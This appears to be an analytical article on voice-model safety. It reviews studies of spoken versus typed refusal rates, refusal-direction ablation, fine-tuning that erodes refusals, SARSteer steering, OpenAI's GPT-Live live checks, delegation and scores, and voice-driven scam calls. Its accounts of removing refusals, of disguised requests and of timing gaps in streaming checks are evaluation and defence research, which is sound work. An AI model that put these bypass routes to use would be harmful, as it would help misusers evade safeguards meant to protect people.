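The voice study had more than 3,800 participants, all in American states without a close Senate race. They heard a recorded clip or held a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI measured the effect on hypothetical party preferences immediately and again a week later. GPT-4o's conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations, and its clips had 78% of the effect of human clips. The table below uses these ratios to match the effects on OpenAI's chart to the four groups.

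| | GPT-4o, immediately | Human, immediately | GPT-4o, a week later | Human, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5.74% | 8.85% | 0.82% | 1.78% |
| Audio clip | 6.08% | 7.82% | −0.72% | 1.19% |

Almost all of the effect had disappeared after a week, for both humans and GPT-4o. After the follow-up, OpenAI played participants clips arguing for the other side to limit any lasting influence.

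The two studies differ too much for their ratings to show whether GPT-4o was less persuasive in speech than in writing. One measured opinions on political topics and the other measured party preferences. They also used different comparisons, professional writers for the text and human speakers for the voice. Researchers would have to present the same arguments to similar people in speech and in writing to find out what speech adds.

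A low rating is also only mildly reassuring about misuse. A model can be useful to a propagandist or a swindler without being more persuasive than a human. If a conversation with GPT-4o has 65% of the effect of one with a human and costs a tenth as much, the same budget buys 6.5 times the effect. OpenAI gives this reason for tracking persuasion in its framework, noting that models could make persuasive content at almost no cost. A shift in party preference also isn't a good guide to whether a frightened person will transfer money to a caller.

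The ratings are out of date in any case. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI beat experts who had prepared and had incentives to win. Both results make it doubtful that a current voice model would still be much less persuasive than an ordinary person, but the experts competed in writing, and the researchers caution that spoken conversation differs in many ways. *The sound of persuasion* did use speech, having 4,300 people talk by phone with AI agents that tried to change their political views. It was designed to compare male-sounding and female-sounding voices, so it doesn't settle whether speech persuades better than text.

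OpenAI no longer rates its models for persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves that risk to other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning with OpenAI's tools and investigations of misuse. The 2026 safety review of GPT-Live therefore included no persuasion rating to compare with the one from 2024. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change when OpenAI made it.

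## Are spoken harmful requests refused as often as typed ones?

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o scored 0.95 for safe answers to typed requests and 0.93 for the same requests read aloud. Academic researchers have made similar comparisons on more than a dozen other models. Several open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 refused spoken requests far less often than typed ones, but most newer models refuse both about equally often. These comparisons use undisguised requests and synthetic voices.

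### The first comparison, in 2024

In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) asked five models 350 harmful questions, both in writing and in a voice generated by Google's text-to-speech software. They asked each question five times, and a separate model judged whether each answer was harmful.

The spoken questions came with a typed instruction to give detailed steps, which by itself makes a model more likely to comply. Adding a version of that instruction to typed questions raised Qwen-Audio's share of harmful answers from 7% to 19%. A fair comparison therefore uses typed questions that also carried the instruction. Compared with those, speech raised the share from 19% to 57% in Qwen-Audio and from 11% to 28% in its successor, Qwen2-Audio. The increases were smaller in SALMONN-7B (50% to 52%) and SALMONN-13B (63% to 69%), but these two were built on a language model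 without safety training, so they refused few typed questions to begin with. In Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only hosted model, the share rose from 0.1% to 0.4%.

Yang and colleagues report that the open-weight models failed on an average of 69% of spoken questions, counting a question as a failure if any of its five answers was harmful. On average, 51% of individual answers were harmful. The higher figure is a better guide to what a persistent user could get, since users can ask again after a refusal.

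### Refusals and harmful answers

A model can fail to refuse without giving harmful help, since it may misunderstand the question, ramble, or discuss the subject harmlessly. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured refusals and harm separately. They used speech software to read aloud the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, in a neutral voice and five emotional ones. To detect refusals, they searched each answer for stock phrases such as "I am sorry". To measure harm, they had GPT-4o judge whether the answer followed the request and gave harmful information. The table shows the results for text and the neutral voice.

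| Model | Not refused, typed | Not refused, spoken | Harmful answer, typed | Harmful answer, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.96% | 6.92% | 2.31% | 1.54% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.92% | 0.38% | 0.96% | 0.19% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.69% | 2.88% | 2.88% | 0.38% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.15% | 5.19% | 1.15% | 3.27% |
| SpeechGPT | 8.85% | 34.62% | 19.04% | 17.50% |
| SALMONN-7B | 19.81% | 82.69% | 23.65% | 34.23% |
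| SALMONN-13B | 30.38% | 79.62% | 48.46% | 72.88% |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.35% | 84.23% | 45.19% | 64.04% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.88% | 3.65% | 2.12% | 1.73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.92% | 8.46% | 1.35% | 3.08% |

Nine of the ten models refused less often when the request was spoken, but only five gave harmful answers more often. Qwen2-Audio, for example, failed to refuse 5 typed requests and 36 spoken ones, but it gave 12 harmful answers to typed requests and only 8 to spoken ones. At least 28 of its 36 non-refusals were therefore not harmful, and at least 7 of its harmful answers to typed requests contained a stock refusal phrase. Typhoon-audio got worse on both measures.

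Emotion also changed the results, but its effect varied by model. Anger raised MiniCPM-o's rate of harmful answers from 3.3% to 8.0%, and disgust raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 3.1% to 4.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that medium-strength emotion is often the riskiest. This was true of five of the ten models, each tested with the emotion that drew the most harmful answers from it, so the pattern is weak at best.

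Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, sorted responses on a finer scale of refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with a warning, and plainly harmful answers. They gave 1,400 unsafe prompts to Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, as text and as speech in one synthetic American woman's voice, and counted only answers that showed the model had understood. Phi-4 refused about 50% of the spoken prompts and gave risky or harmful answers to 10%, while Qwen2-Audio refused 46% and gave risky or harmful answers to 11%. Most of the other responses were harmless answers. On controversial topics, for example, Phi-4 refused 10% of prompts but gave risky or harmful answers to 1%.

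By the researchers' measure, safety fell 31% from text to speech for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4. The toxicity of the unsafe answers (how abusive their language was) rose slightly with speech for Phi-4 but fell slightly for Qwen2-Audio. Toxicity is a poor guide to misuse, because a clear and courteous explanation of how to commit fraud would score close to zero. Another weakness is that the automatic judge's safety labels matched one researcher's hand labels on a sample only 68% of the time.

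An answer that a judge calls harmful may still be useless. These experiments check whether an answer goes along with the request, not whether its instructions are correct or tell the user anything a web search wouldn't. The harmful-answer columns still estimate misuse better than the refusal columns, but they probably overestimate it.

### Newer models

The largest comparison, *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), finds almost no gap between spoken and typed requests. It uses 8,708 explicitly harmful items in English and Chinese, covering subjects from weapons and financial crime to hazardous medical advice. CosyVoice3 generated the speech by imitating a pool of real recordings. An answer counts as safe if it refuses, or redirects the user without giving harmful details.

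| Model, in English | Safe answers, typed | Safe answers, spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% |

GPT-4o's audio model, tested only with speech, scored 97.0%. Varying the accent, age and emotion of the voices and adding background noise made little difference in English but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score in Chinese from 88.1% to 84.7%.

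Gemini 3 Pro's result is unusual because it failed less than half as often on spoken requests as on typed ones. The test counts only a refusal or redirection as correct for some medical, legal and financial questions that a capable model might reasonably answer, so the low typed score doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini 3 Pro helps criminals more readily than the small models do. Wang and colleagues don't explain why speech helped, but they noticed that typed versions of deliberately disguised requests tended to draw longer and more detailed harmful answers than spoken versions. Disguised requests get through far more often in both forms.

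Their audio was also easy to understand, because they discarded any clip in which speech recognition got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones. So speakers who are hard to transcribe are under-represented, and refusals may differ most for them.

A small difference between how often a model refuses spoken and typed requests for weapons doesn't guarantee a small difference on other subjects. Wang and colleagues also asked models to repeat, format or save secrets such as card numbers and passwords. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the secret in 24% of typed cases and 78% of spoken ones, though it is debatable how harmful it is to read back a number the user has just said.

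Sometimes only the speaker's voice makes a request risky, and a typed test can't reveal whether a model takes the voice into account. For example, an adult who asks how to use a power drill should get an answer, but a small child should be told to fetch a grown-up. When a child's voice made requests like this, Gemini 3 Pro took the child into account 40% of the time, compared with 85% when the researchers stated in writing that the speaker was a child. The model could usually detect a child's voice, since it recognised one in 83% of cases when asked directly. GPT-4o's audio model answered all of these requests as if an adult had asked.

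### Blunt requests and everyday ones

Which requests are tested can matter far more than whether they are spoken or typed. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the spoken requests. In Han, Jeon and colleagues' *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark of assistants such as those in smart glasses, the model's 7-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers to 77%.

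That benchmark pairs 2,902 harmful spoken queries with short videos filmed from the user's point of view. People wrote 393 of the queries, language models generated the rest, and OpenAI's speech software read them all aloud. One query asks for help secretly recording someone in the room. An answer counts as unsafe if it gives practical help, even if it also contains a warning. The open-weight models gave unsafe written answers to between 54% and 87% of the queries, Gemini 3 Flash to 58%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 to 16%. The main results all use spoken queries, so they don't show whether typing would have made a difference.

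AdvBench requests are blunt, and developers have known about them since 2023, so models may have learned to refuse them especially well. People who want to misuse an assistant are more likely to ask in everyday language, which makes a harmful purpose harder to spot. High refusal rates on blunt requests are therefore weak evidence of how often models refuse harmful requests in real use, whether typed or spoken.

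Han and colleagues also asked nine of the models what the user intended and who might get hurt. Gemini 3 Flash understood 71% of the harmful queries but still answered half of those. Six of the seven open-weight models misunderstood more than half of the queries, so their main problem was comprehension. Better audio processing or reasoning could help those models, while Gemini needs to refuse more of the harmful queries it already understands.

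### Why refusals may fail to carry over

Developers usually build an open-weight speech model from a text model that already refuses harmful requests. They attach a sound encoder, which turns a recording into numbers the language model can process, and then train the combined model on audio. If the refusal training came before the encoder was added, it included no spoken requests. A spoken request might then reach the language model in a form that doesn't trigger a refusal. The audio training might also weaken the refusal behaviour itself, in which case the model should refuse harmful typed requests less often too.

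Yang and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much changes to the model and the switch to speech each contribute. Qwen-7B-Chat, the text model they treat as the basis of Qwen-Audio, gave harmful answers 7% of the time. Qwen-Audio gave them 19% of the time to the same typed prompts and 57% of the time to spoken ones. On these numbers, about 12 points of the increase came from changes to the model and about 37 from the switch to speech. For Qwen2-Audio, the corresponding figures are 4 and 17 points. The split is approximate because the audio models' training may have differed from the text model's in other ways.

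**Where refusal depends on the language model.** Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested which part of a speech model its refusals depend on. They gave five open-weight models synthetic recordings of 588 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same subject. At any point in the model, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The average difference between the states for harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction *r*, and the researchers removed whatever part of the state lay along it:

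new state = state − (state · *r*) *r*

If the state were (3, 4) and the direction (0, 1), removing the direction would leave (3, 0), which they would then scale to the original length of 5, giving (5, 0). If refusals depend on the direction at that point, removing it should make the model less likely to refuse. They measured this by comparing the probability that the answer opens like a refusal ("I'm sorry") with the probability that it opens like a helpful reply ("Sure").

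In Qwen2.5-Omni, the original average corresponded to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of refusal. Removing the direction at layer 16 of the 28-layer language model brought the odds to slightly below even. Removing the equivalent direction where the encoder's output enters the language model changed almost nothing. A direction calculated from typed prompts had 99% as much effect on speech. The other four models also depended much more on the middle and later layers of the language model than on the entry point.

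This is good evidence that when these models refuse speech, they rely on mechanisms inherited from the text model. It fits with Billa's finding that the model Ultravox produces something like a transcript internally. But Foo and Lee looked mainly at requests the models already tended to refuse, so they did not show why other spoken requests get through. Their main effect also partly reflects how the prompts were phrased, since it shrank to about a quarter of its size on a logarithmic scale when the harmless prompts were worded more naturally. Changing the likely opening also didn't always change the answer. The same intervention turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

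**Whether speech looks different inside the model.** The evidence for this explanation is less direct and partly contradictory. Yang and colleagues plotted the internal states of Qwen-Audio and found that harmful and harmless questions formed separate clusters when typed but mixed together when spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, spoken harmful and harmless questions stayed apart, but with a narrower gap than typed ones. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) plotted Qwen2-Audio's states at several layers, using harmful questions from the same collection. It found that spoken harmful and harmless questions were already separate in the earliest layers, whereas typed ones separated only later.

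Both groups conclude that speech and text look different inside the model, but they disagree about whether speech makes harmful requests harder or easier to tell apart from harmless ones. Their plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which distorts distances. More importantly, a visible difference may not affect the model's behaviour. Foo and Lee could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, yet removing the direction at that layer had only about a seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16.

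In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tested whether audio training erodes refusals by giving three open-weight models extra training on harmless spoken questions. After training on a random half of one dataset, the share of spoken AdvBench requests that got harmful answers rose from 0.2% to 12% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 8% to 18% in Audio Flamingo 3, but fell slightly in Kimi-Audio, from 4.6% to 2.9%. In the worst case, where the harmless training examples resembled harmful ones, Kimi-Audio's rate reached 87%.

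The sound encoder stayed fixed throughout, so the damage must have been in the language model. Roh and colleagues report that the models still detected harmful content but stopped refusing it, because the training had weakened the later layers on which refusals depend. A typed safety instruction brought harmful answers back to almost zero, which suggests that the models could still refuse. Companies that adapt a speech model for their own customers risk the same damage, since the experiment shows that audio training can cause it, though not that the original developers' training did.

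Measuring how much each explanation matters would require training two copies of one model that differ only in whether the refusal examples include speech. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemini resisted spoken requests because Google trained it on several kinds of input from the start. This is plausible, but Google publishes too little about the training for anyone to check, and Gemini also had a separate safety filter that could explain the resistance.

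### SARSteer: a defence without retraining

Adding a written instruction to refuse unethical requests is a simple way to get more refusals, but it tends to cause over-refusal. *AOR-Bench* (2026) defines over-refusal as refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible, for example because a programming question contains the word "kill". In speech, words that sound threatening may also be harmless if the background sounds show that the situation is innocent.

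Lin and colleagues tested such an instruction on Qwen2-Audio with pairs of similar spoken questions, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. With the instruction, the model refused 90% of the harmful questions, up from 62%, but it also refused 64% of the harmless ones, up from 22%. It still refused less than 3% of requests on a general test of audio tasks, so an ordinary check would not have revealed the added refusals of harmless questions.

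Their alternative, SARSteer, changes the model's internal state while it answers. First, the model processes each of 100 harmful spoken questions twice, once alone and once with the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that" added. The average difference between the two internal states gives a direction that points towards refusing. Because the recording is the same both times, the direction comes from the typed sentence.

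Adding this refusal direction unmodified would also push the model to refuse harmless questions. SARSteer therefore runs 100 harmless spoken questions through the model and finds the ten directions along which the model's internal states vary most. It removes the part of the refusal direction that lies along those ten, using the same kind of calculation as Foo and Lee. SARSteer then adds a tenth of what remains to the internal state at each step as the model writes its answer, without changing the model's parameters.

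SARSteer cut harmful answers to the harmful spoken questions from 52% to 11% in Qwen2-Audio and from 16% to 10% in Kimi-Audio. Lin and colleagues also calculate a balanced score, which averages the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless ones not refused. Without a defence, Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0% of the harmful questions and didn't refuse 78.4% of the harmless ones, for a balanced score of 70.2%. SARSteer raised this to 80.0%, whereas the written instruction lowered it to 63.2%. Kimi-Audio's score rose from 61% to 89% with SARSteer. When the researchers left out the subtraction, harmful answers stayed about as rare but the balanced score dropped, so that step seems to protect harmless questions from being refused. On pairs based on AdvBench, however, Qwen2-Audio's balanced score hardly moved (85.2% to 85.0%).

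Lin and colleagues took the direction from text because directions taken from speech had backfired. Pushing Qwen2-Audio along the direction from harmful spoken questions to harmless ones raised its share of harmful answers from 52% to 84%. They attribute this to spoken questions being arranged differently from typed ones inside the model. A simpler explanation may be that the push made the model treat harmful questions as harmless, so it refused fewer of them. But that wouldn't explain why another direction, from answers that complied to answers that refused, failed even more badly in the same model.

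SARSteer requires access to the model's internal state. A company that hosts a speech model has that access and could add SARSteer without retraining. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it would leave SARSteer out.

### From small models to hosted ones

Google's Gemini is the only family of hosted models for which these studies compare plain typed and spoken requests directly.

| Model | Failure counted | Typed | Spoken | Study |
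|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Harmful answer | 0.1% | 0.4% | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Harmful answer | 2.1% | 1.7% | Feng and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Harmful answer | 1.4% | 3.1% | Feng and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No refusal or safe redirection | 10.7% | 7.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No refusal or safe redirection | 17.5% | 7.9% | Wang and colleagues |

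Speech made two of these models less safe and three safer. None had a jump close to Qwen-Audio's, from 19% to 57%, so the early results for small models are a bad guide to how much speech weakens a leading hosted model. Size and hosting may not be the main reason, though, since the open-weight models Kimi-Audio and Qwen3-Omni lost at most a percentage point. How well the developer trained the underlying text model and how carefully it added audio probably matter more.

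Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 7 harmful answers to typed requests and 16 to spoken ones, a small difference that could still matter. If that ratio held for real requests and everybody switched from typing to speaking, successful misuse would rise 2.3-fold from a low level. With so few harmful answers, the true ratio could be considerably lower or higher.

Hosted products may also have safeguards that these experiments didn't test. Researchers normally reach a model through its programming interface, where the filters can differ from those in the consumer app, so the app may block an answer that the model produces. The results for the small models are more informative about products that other companies build on them, such as a cheap voice assistant, because a builder who adds no filter relies only on the model's refusals.

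## GPT-Live in 2026: checking a conversation while it happens

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode with two full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time. Paying users get GPT-Live-1, and free users get the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini. Two limitations made the older Advanced Voice Mode harder to misuse. It waited for the user to finish, so a safeguard could check a complete request, and it reasoned poorly, so it was a weak source of technical help. GPT-Live has neither limitation, so OpenAI now relies on checks that run during the conversation and on the safeguards of a stronger model in the background.

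### No finished message

Advanced Voice Mode was turn-based, so it began its answer only after a silence. In GPT-Live, sound flows in and out of the voice model continuously, and OpenAI says the model decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool.

But much of the software around the model still needs separate messages. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) lists the chat display and parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure among the systems that work on turns. A server therefore divides the conversation into messages as it happens, using partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor. The wording, timing and even speaker of the newest message can change as more speech arrives. The server makes the message final once one person has held the floor long enough.

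Suppose a woman says, "Help me write a text to my grandmother," and pauses to think. GPT-Live says "mhmm", and she goes on, "that looks as if it came from her bank." During the pause, the provisional message would look like an affectionate request. A check would detect the attempted fraud only in the final message, and GPT-Live might already be answering by then.

Uberti and Malkani describe the same trade-off for the rest of the product. If the server finalises messages early, the record becomes fragmented, but waiting delays every feature that depends on the transcript. OpenAI therefore keeps two records, a provisional one for the chat display and a final one for uses such as analytics. The engineers don't say which record the safety checks use.

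When GPT-Live waits for the user to finish, a check can judge the whole request much as before, but the design no longer guarantees that wait. OpenAI also gave the audio its own path through the system so that a slow tool or service elsewhere can't interrupt the speech. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, the safety checks run alongside the conversation. If they are outside the audio path, a slow check can't delay an answer and can only interrupt it after it has begun.

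### What happens when a check fires

A text chatbot can withhold or delete a bad answer, but a voice model can't take back words the user has already heard, so the responses OpenAI lists mostly affect what comes next. The mildest is to steer the model towards a safer answer and let the conversation continue. The system can also interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, or show written support resources. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation. For conversations about self-harm, OpenAI adapted the support procedure from typed chat, which can include expert-vetted crisis helplines.

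How much a late interruption helps depends on the harm. Someone who hears the first of ten steps for making a weapon has gained little, so cutting off the other nine still helps. A sexual remark to a teenager does harm as soon as the teenager hears it. Ending a call also has a downside when the alarm is false, or when a user in distress has just started to talk about it, so there is good reason to have gentler options.

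Written resources are of little use to someone who is driving and no use to someone who can't read. Voice is especially useful to these people, so the spoken message matters more for them.

OpenAI's automated monitors for biological and chemical weapons can end a call, but the user can start another. The monitors can also "degrade user experience for repeated abuse", although OpenAI doesn't explain what gets worse. OpenAI also acts against individual users where it considers this necessary, using the same monitoring and review as for typed chat. In the formula for successful misuses, live checks reduce the share of attempts that get through, and action against users reduces the number of attempts.

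OpenAI trained the models to behave age-appropriately with teenagers, and parents can switch off a teenager's access to voice. Linked parents may also receive a warning about signs of possible self-harm. Since 31 July, OpenAI has put a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, in supported audio from GPT-Live. The watermark can help someone trace a recording to OpenAI, but it doesn't warn a person listening to the voice.

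OpenAI says it designed the live safeguards to be on a par with those for text. It gives no figures for how quickly they react, how much of a bad answer the user hears before they do, or how often they miss something or raise a false alarm, though in 2024 it published error rates for the classifier that kept GPT-4o to its preset voice. The evidence that GPT-Live is safer comes from tests of its answers, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the live checks were running during those tests.

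### Delegation to a stronger model

When a question calls for a web search, long reasoning or work with tools, GPT-Live passes it to another model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this delegation. Uberti and Malkani explain that a server gives GPT-5.5 the conversation's initial context at the start of each voice session so that it can respond quickly. GPT-Live keeps talking while the other model works, then adds the result to the conversation. Users of GPT-Live-1 can choose how much reasoning they want, but GPT-Live-1 mini always uses the fast version, GPT-5.5 Instant.

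Delegation accounts for most of the improvement in science and web-search scores over Advanced Voice Mode. It gives students much better help with chemistry, and it would give the same help to someone trying to make a poison if the safeguards failed. But a harmful request that needs GPT-5.5's abilities also has to get past GPT-5.5's refusal training.

This should also make refusal transfer less of a problem for difficult requests. OpenAI describes the background model in the version for outside developers as a text model. If the same is true in ChatGPT, GPT-Live works much like a cascaded system whenever it delegates, and has the same advantages for refusals and classifiers.

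The weak point is that GPT-Live decides what to delegate. A scammer who wants a plausible story about a stolen wallet doesn't need GPT-5.5, so GPT-Live may answer alone, and then only its own refusals and the live checks can stop the scammer. GPT-Live might also leave out an incriminating detail when it delegates a task, but that risk is smaller because the two models share the conversation's context.

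OpenAI's assessment of severe risks depends on this division of work. Its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews launches, concluded that without delegation, neither GPT-Live model could plausibly reach the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons, hacking or AI self-improvement. High is the level at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards under its framework. OpenAI ran no tests for self-improvement, reasoning that both models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. It relies on the safeguards of the model that does the work when a task is delegated.

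The argument about hacking also depends on what GPT-Live couldn't do at launch. It couldn't run code and had little access to tools except through other models, and OpenAI promised to reassess the safeguards before giving it more. By 3 August, less than four weeks later, people could use ChatGPT's voice mode in the desktop app to control their computer and coordinate software agents. If other models carry out those actions, their safeguards still apply, but a spoken request can now have far wider effects than it could in July. Outside developers can also choose another company's model for the background work, and the safeguards on that work then depend on which model they choose.

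### Two new test sets

OpenAI tested the GPT-Live models with delegation switched on and compared each with its predecessor. For the first set of tests, it took recordings from users who had agreed to share them and removed personal information. OpenAI says it then transcribed the audio, generated an answer and judged whether the answer was safe. It is unclear from this description whether the models received the recordings or the transcripts. If they received transcripts, the test used real users' words but could not measure the effects of their voices.

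A score of 1 is perfect in both tables.

| Real users' requests | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

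For the second set, OpenAI generated written requests from its safety policies, focusing on difficult and borderline cases, and converted them into speech. The models definitely received audio in this set.

| Synthetic requests | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
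| Gore | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Hate | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Personal data | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Mental health | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

*One Model Talks* describes these scores as the rate at which the models flagged disallowed content, but the scores measure how safe the models' answers were.

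Illicit behaviour is the category closest to misuse. If the scores are shares of safe answers, the paid model, GPT-Live-1, cut failures from 26 to 3 per hundred on real requests and from 37 to 3 on synthetic ones. The free mini model cut them from 40 to 6 and from 37 to 3. The free model still failed about twice as often as the paid one on real requests, so paying for ChatGPT's voice mode would not make it easier to misuse.

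At launch, OpenAI kept the older voice modes available because GPT-Live didn't yet support video or screen sharing. Anyone GPT-Live refused could therefore try Advanced Voice Mode, which did much worse on illicit behaviour in both tests. A safer default protects ordinary users, but it doesn't stop a determined misuser while the older model is still available.

### How the choice of requests favours the new model

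OpenAI built each category of the real-user set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled badly. This is a sensible way to check whether known problems are fixed, but it exaggerates the improvement.

For example, suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 requests, and 40 of those requests defeat both. A tester collects the 100 requests that the older model failed and adds 300 of the 900 that it handled well. On these 400, the older model scores 0.75. The newer one fails on 40 of the first group and, on average, 20 of the second, so it scores 0.85. The newer model appears ten points better only because the tester deliberately included all of the older model's failures.

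The selection can't have been equally strict in every category, since Advanced Voice Mode still scored 0.96 on sexual content. A less than ideal answer may still have counted as safe. OpenAI also scored the latest version of the older model, which may have improved since the original conversations. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of the 23-point gain on illicit behaviour comes from selection.

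The synthetic set is less exposed to this problem. OpenAI focused on areas where it expected its existing models to do badly, but it wrote the requests from its policies rather than collecting individual failures. The rise from 0.63 to 0.97 is therefore better evidence of a real improvement. However, the same policies presumably shaped the safety training too, which would make the test resemble the training. OpenAI also cautions that a strong result on clear, constructed requests may not carry over to real use, where requests are more ambiguous, conversations are longer and some users keep pushing.

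### The fall on emotional reliance

Emotional reliance, meaning a user's dependence on the AI for emotional support, is more a harm to the user than a form of misuse. It is also the only category where GPT-Live-1 did worse than its predecessor. The score on real requests fell from 0.88 to 0.82, meaning failures rose from 12 to 18 per hundred, even though the choice of requests should have favoured the new model.

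OpenAI reports that the fall was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. It doesn't give the number of requests, but there were probably fewer than 300, since a standard test would usually find a fall of this size significant with about that many. With 200 requests, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 13 points to a gain of 1. The result therefore doesn't establish whether GPT-Live-1 is worse or just as good.

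On the synthetic requests, the score for the same category rose from 0.72 to 0.91. The two sets may give contradictory results because reliance tends to build up over a long relationship, which a constructed request can only hint at. GPT-Live is also more pleasant to talk to, which could plausibly encourage more dependence. Human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to the older voice mode 75.7% of the time. OpenAI has begun longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance among users, which is better suited to this question than either test.

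### What the scores leave open

Neither set measures how often GPT-Live fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult requests for both. Before the launch, OpenAI sent a growing share of real voice sessions to both GPT-Live and the older Advanced Voice Mode, but users heard only the older model. Uberti and Malkani describe using this silent test to find engineering faults, such as overloaded components and race conditions when users disconnected. Scoring the safety of GPT-Live's unheard answers could also have given a failure rate, but only a rough one, because users were reacting to the older model's answers.

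Neither set compares speech with text. OpenAI could have typed the same requests to GPT-5.5, or to GPT-Live's own background model, and compared the answers. Without such a comparison, a score of 0.97 can't show whether harmful help is easier or harder to get by speaking than by typing. OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o are still more informative on this point because they used the same requests in both forms, although ChatGPT no longer uses that model by default.

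OpenAI also asked internal and external testers to attack the models in several languages, with all safeguards outside the models switched off. They began with a version that had no safety training and tested twice more as OpenAI improved it. They covered scams, manipulation, impersonation, identification of speakers, and voices that sound like a child's. The early rounds led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. Voice imitation was less of a problem because the models followed OpenAI's policy on it from the start. OpenAI concludes that its fixes were robust, but it doesn't publish the number of testers, any results for scams, or a breakdown of its scores by language or accent. It acknowledges that GPT-Live is less fluent in some languages.

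The scores also describe the July models. According to *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers have had a newer version since 15 October. It recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. The July results may not hold for this version, because following instructions better could make it keep more closely to its safety rules or comply more readily with a user who has bad intentions.

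### Comparison with other companies

OpenAI's published launch safety tests compare GPT-Live only with the company's earlier voice models, so the scores don't show how safe it is relative to products from Google, Anthropic or Meta. Google's Gemini Live also offers continuous conversation and, unlike GPT-Live at launch, includes camera and screen sharing. With these features, the model receives more information about the user's situation and Google has more to check.

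The closest comparisons come from the independent experiments on spoken requests. Wang and colleagues tested Gemini models alongside GPT-4o's audio model, and Han and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash alongside Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. These experiments tested models, not the complete voice products with their live checks. They also used different requests from those used to test GPT-Live, so their results can't be compared directly with its 0.97.

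A fair comparison would put the same requests to each company's voice product. OpenAI can't easily share its users' recordings, but its synthetic requests contain no private conversations, so it could let an outside tester run them on rival products. Keeping the requests unpublished would also keep developers from training on them.

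## Voice agents and fraudulent phone calls

Phone scammers have long been able to send a recorded message to millions of numbers, but a recording can't answer questions, and a human caller can handle only one call at a time. Voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's voice, doesn't remove this limit, because someone still has to decide what the cloned voice says next. A speech model can make that decision and adapt its story if, for example, the person who answers says that she banks elsewhere or that her husband handles the money. One operator can therefore run as many of these conversations at once as he can pay for.

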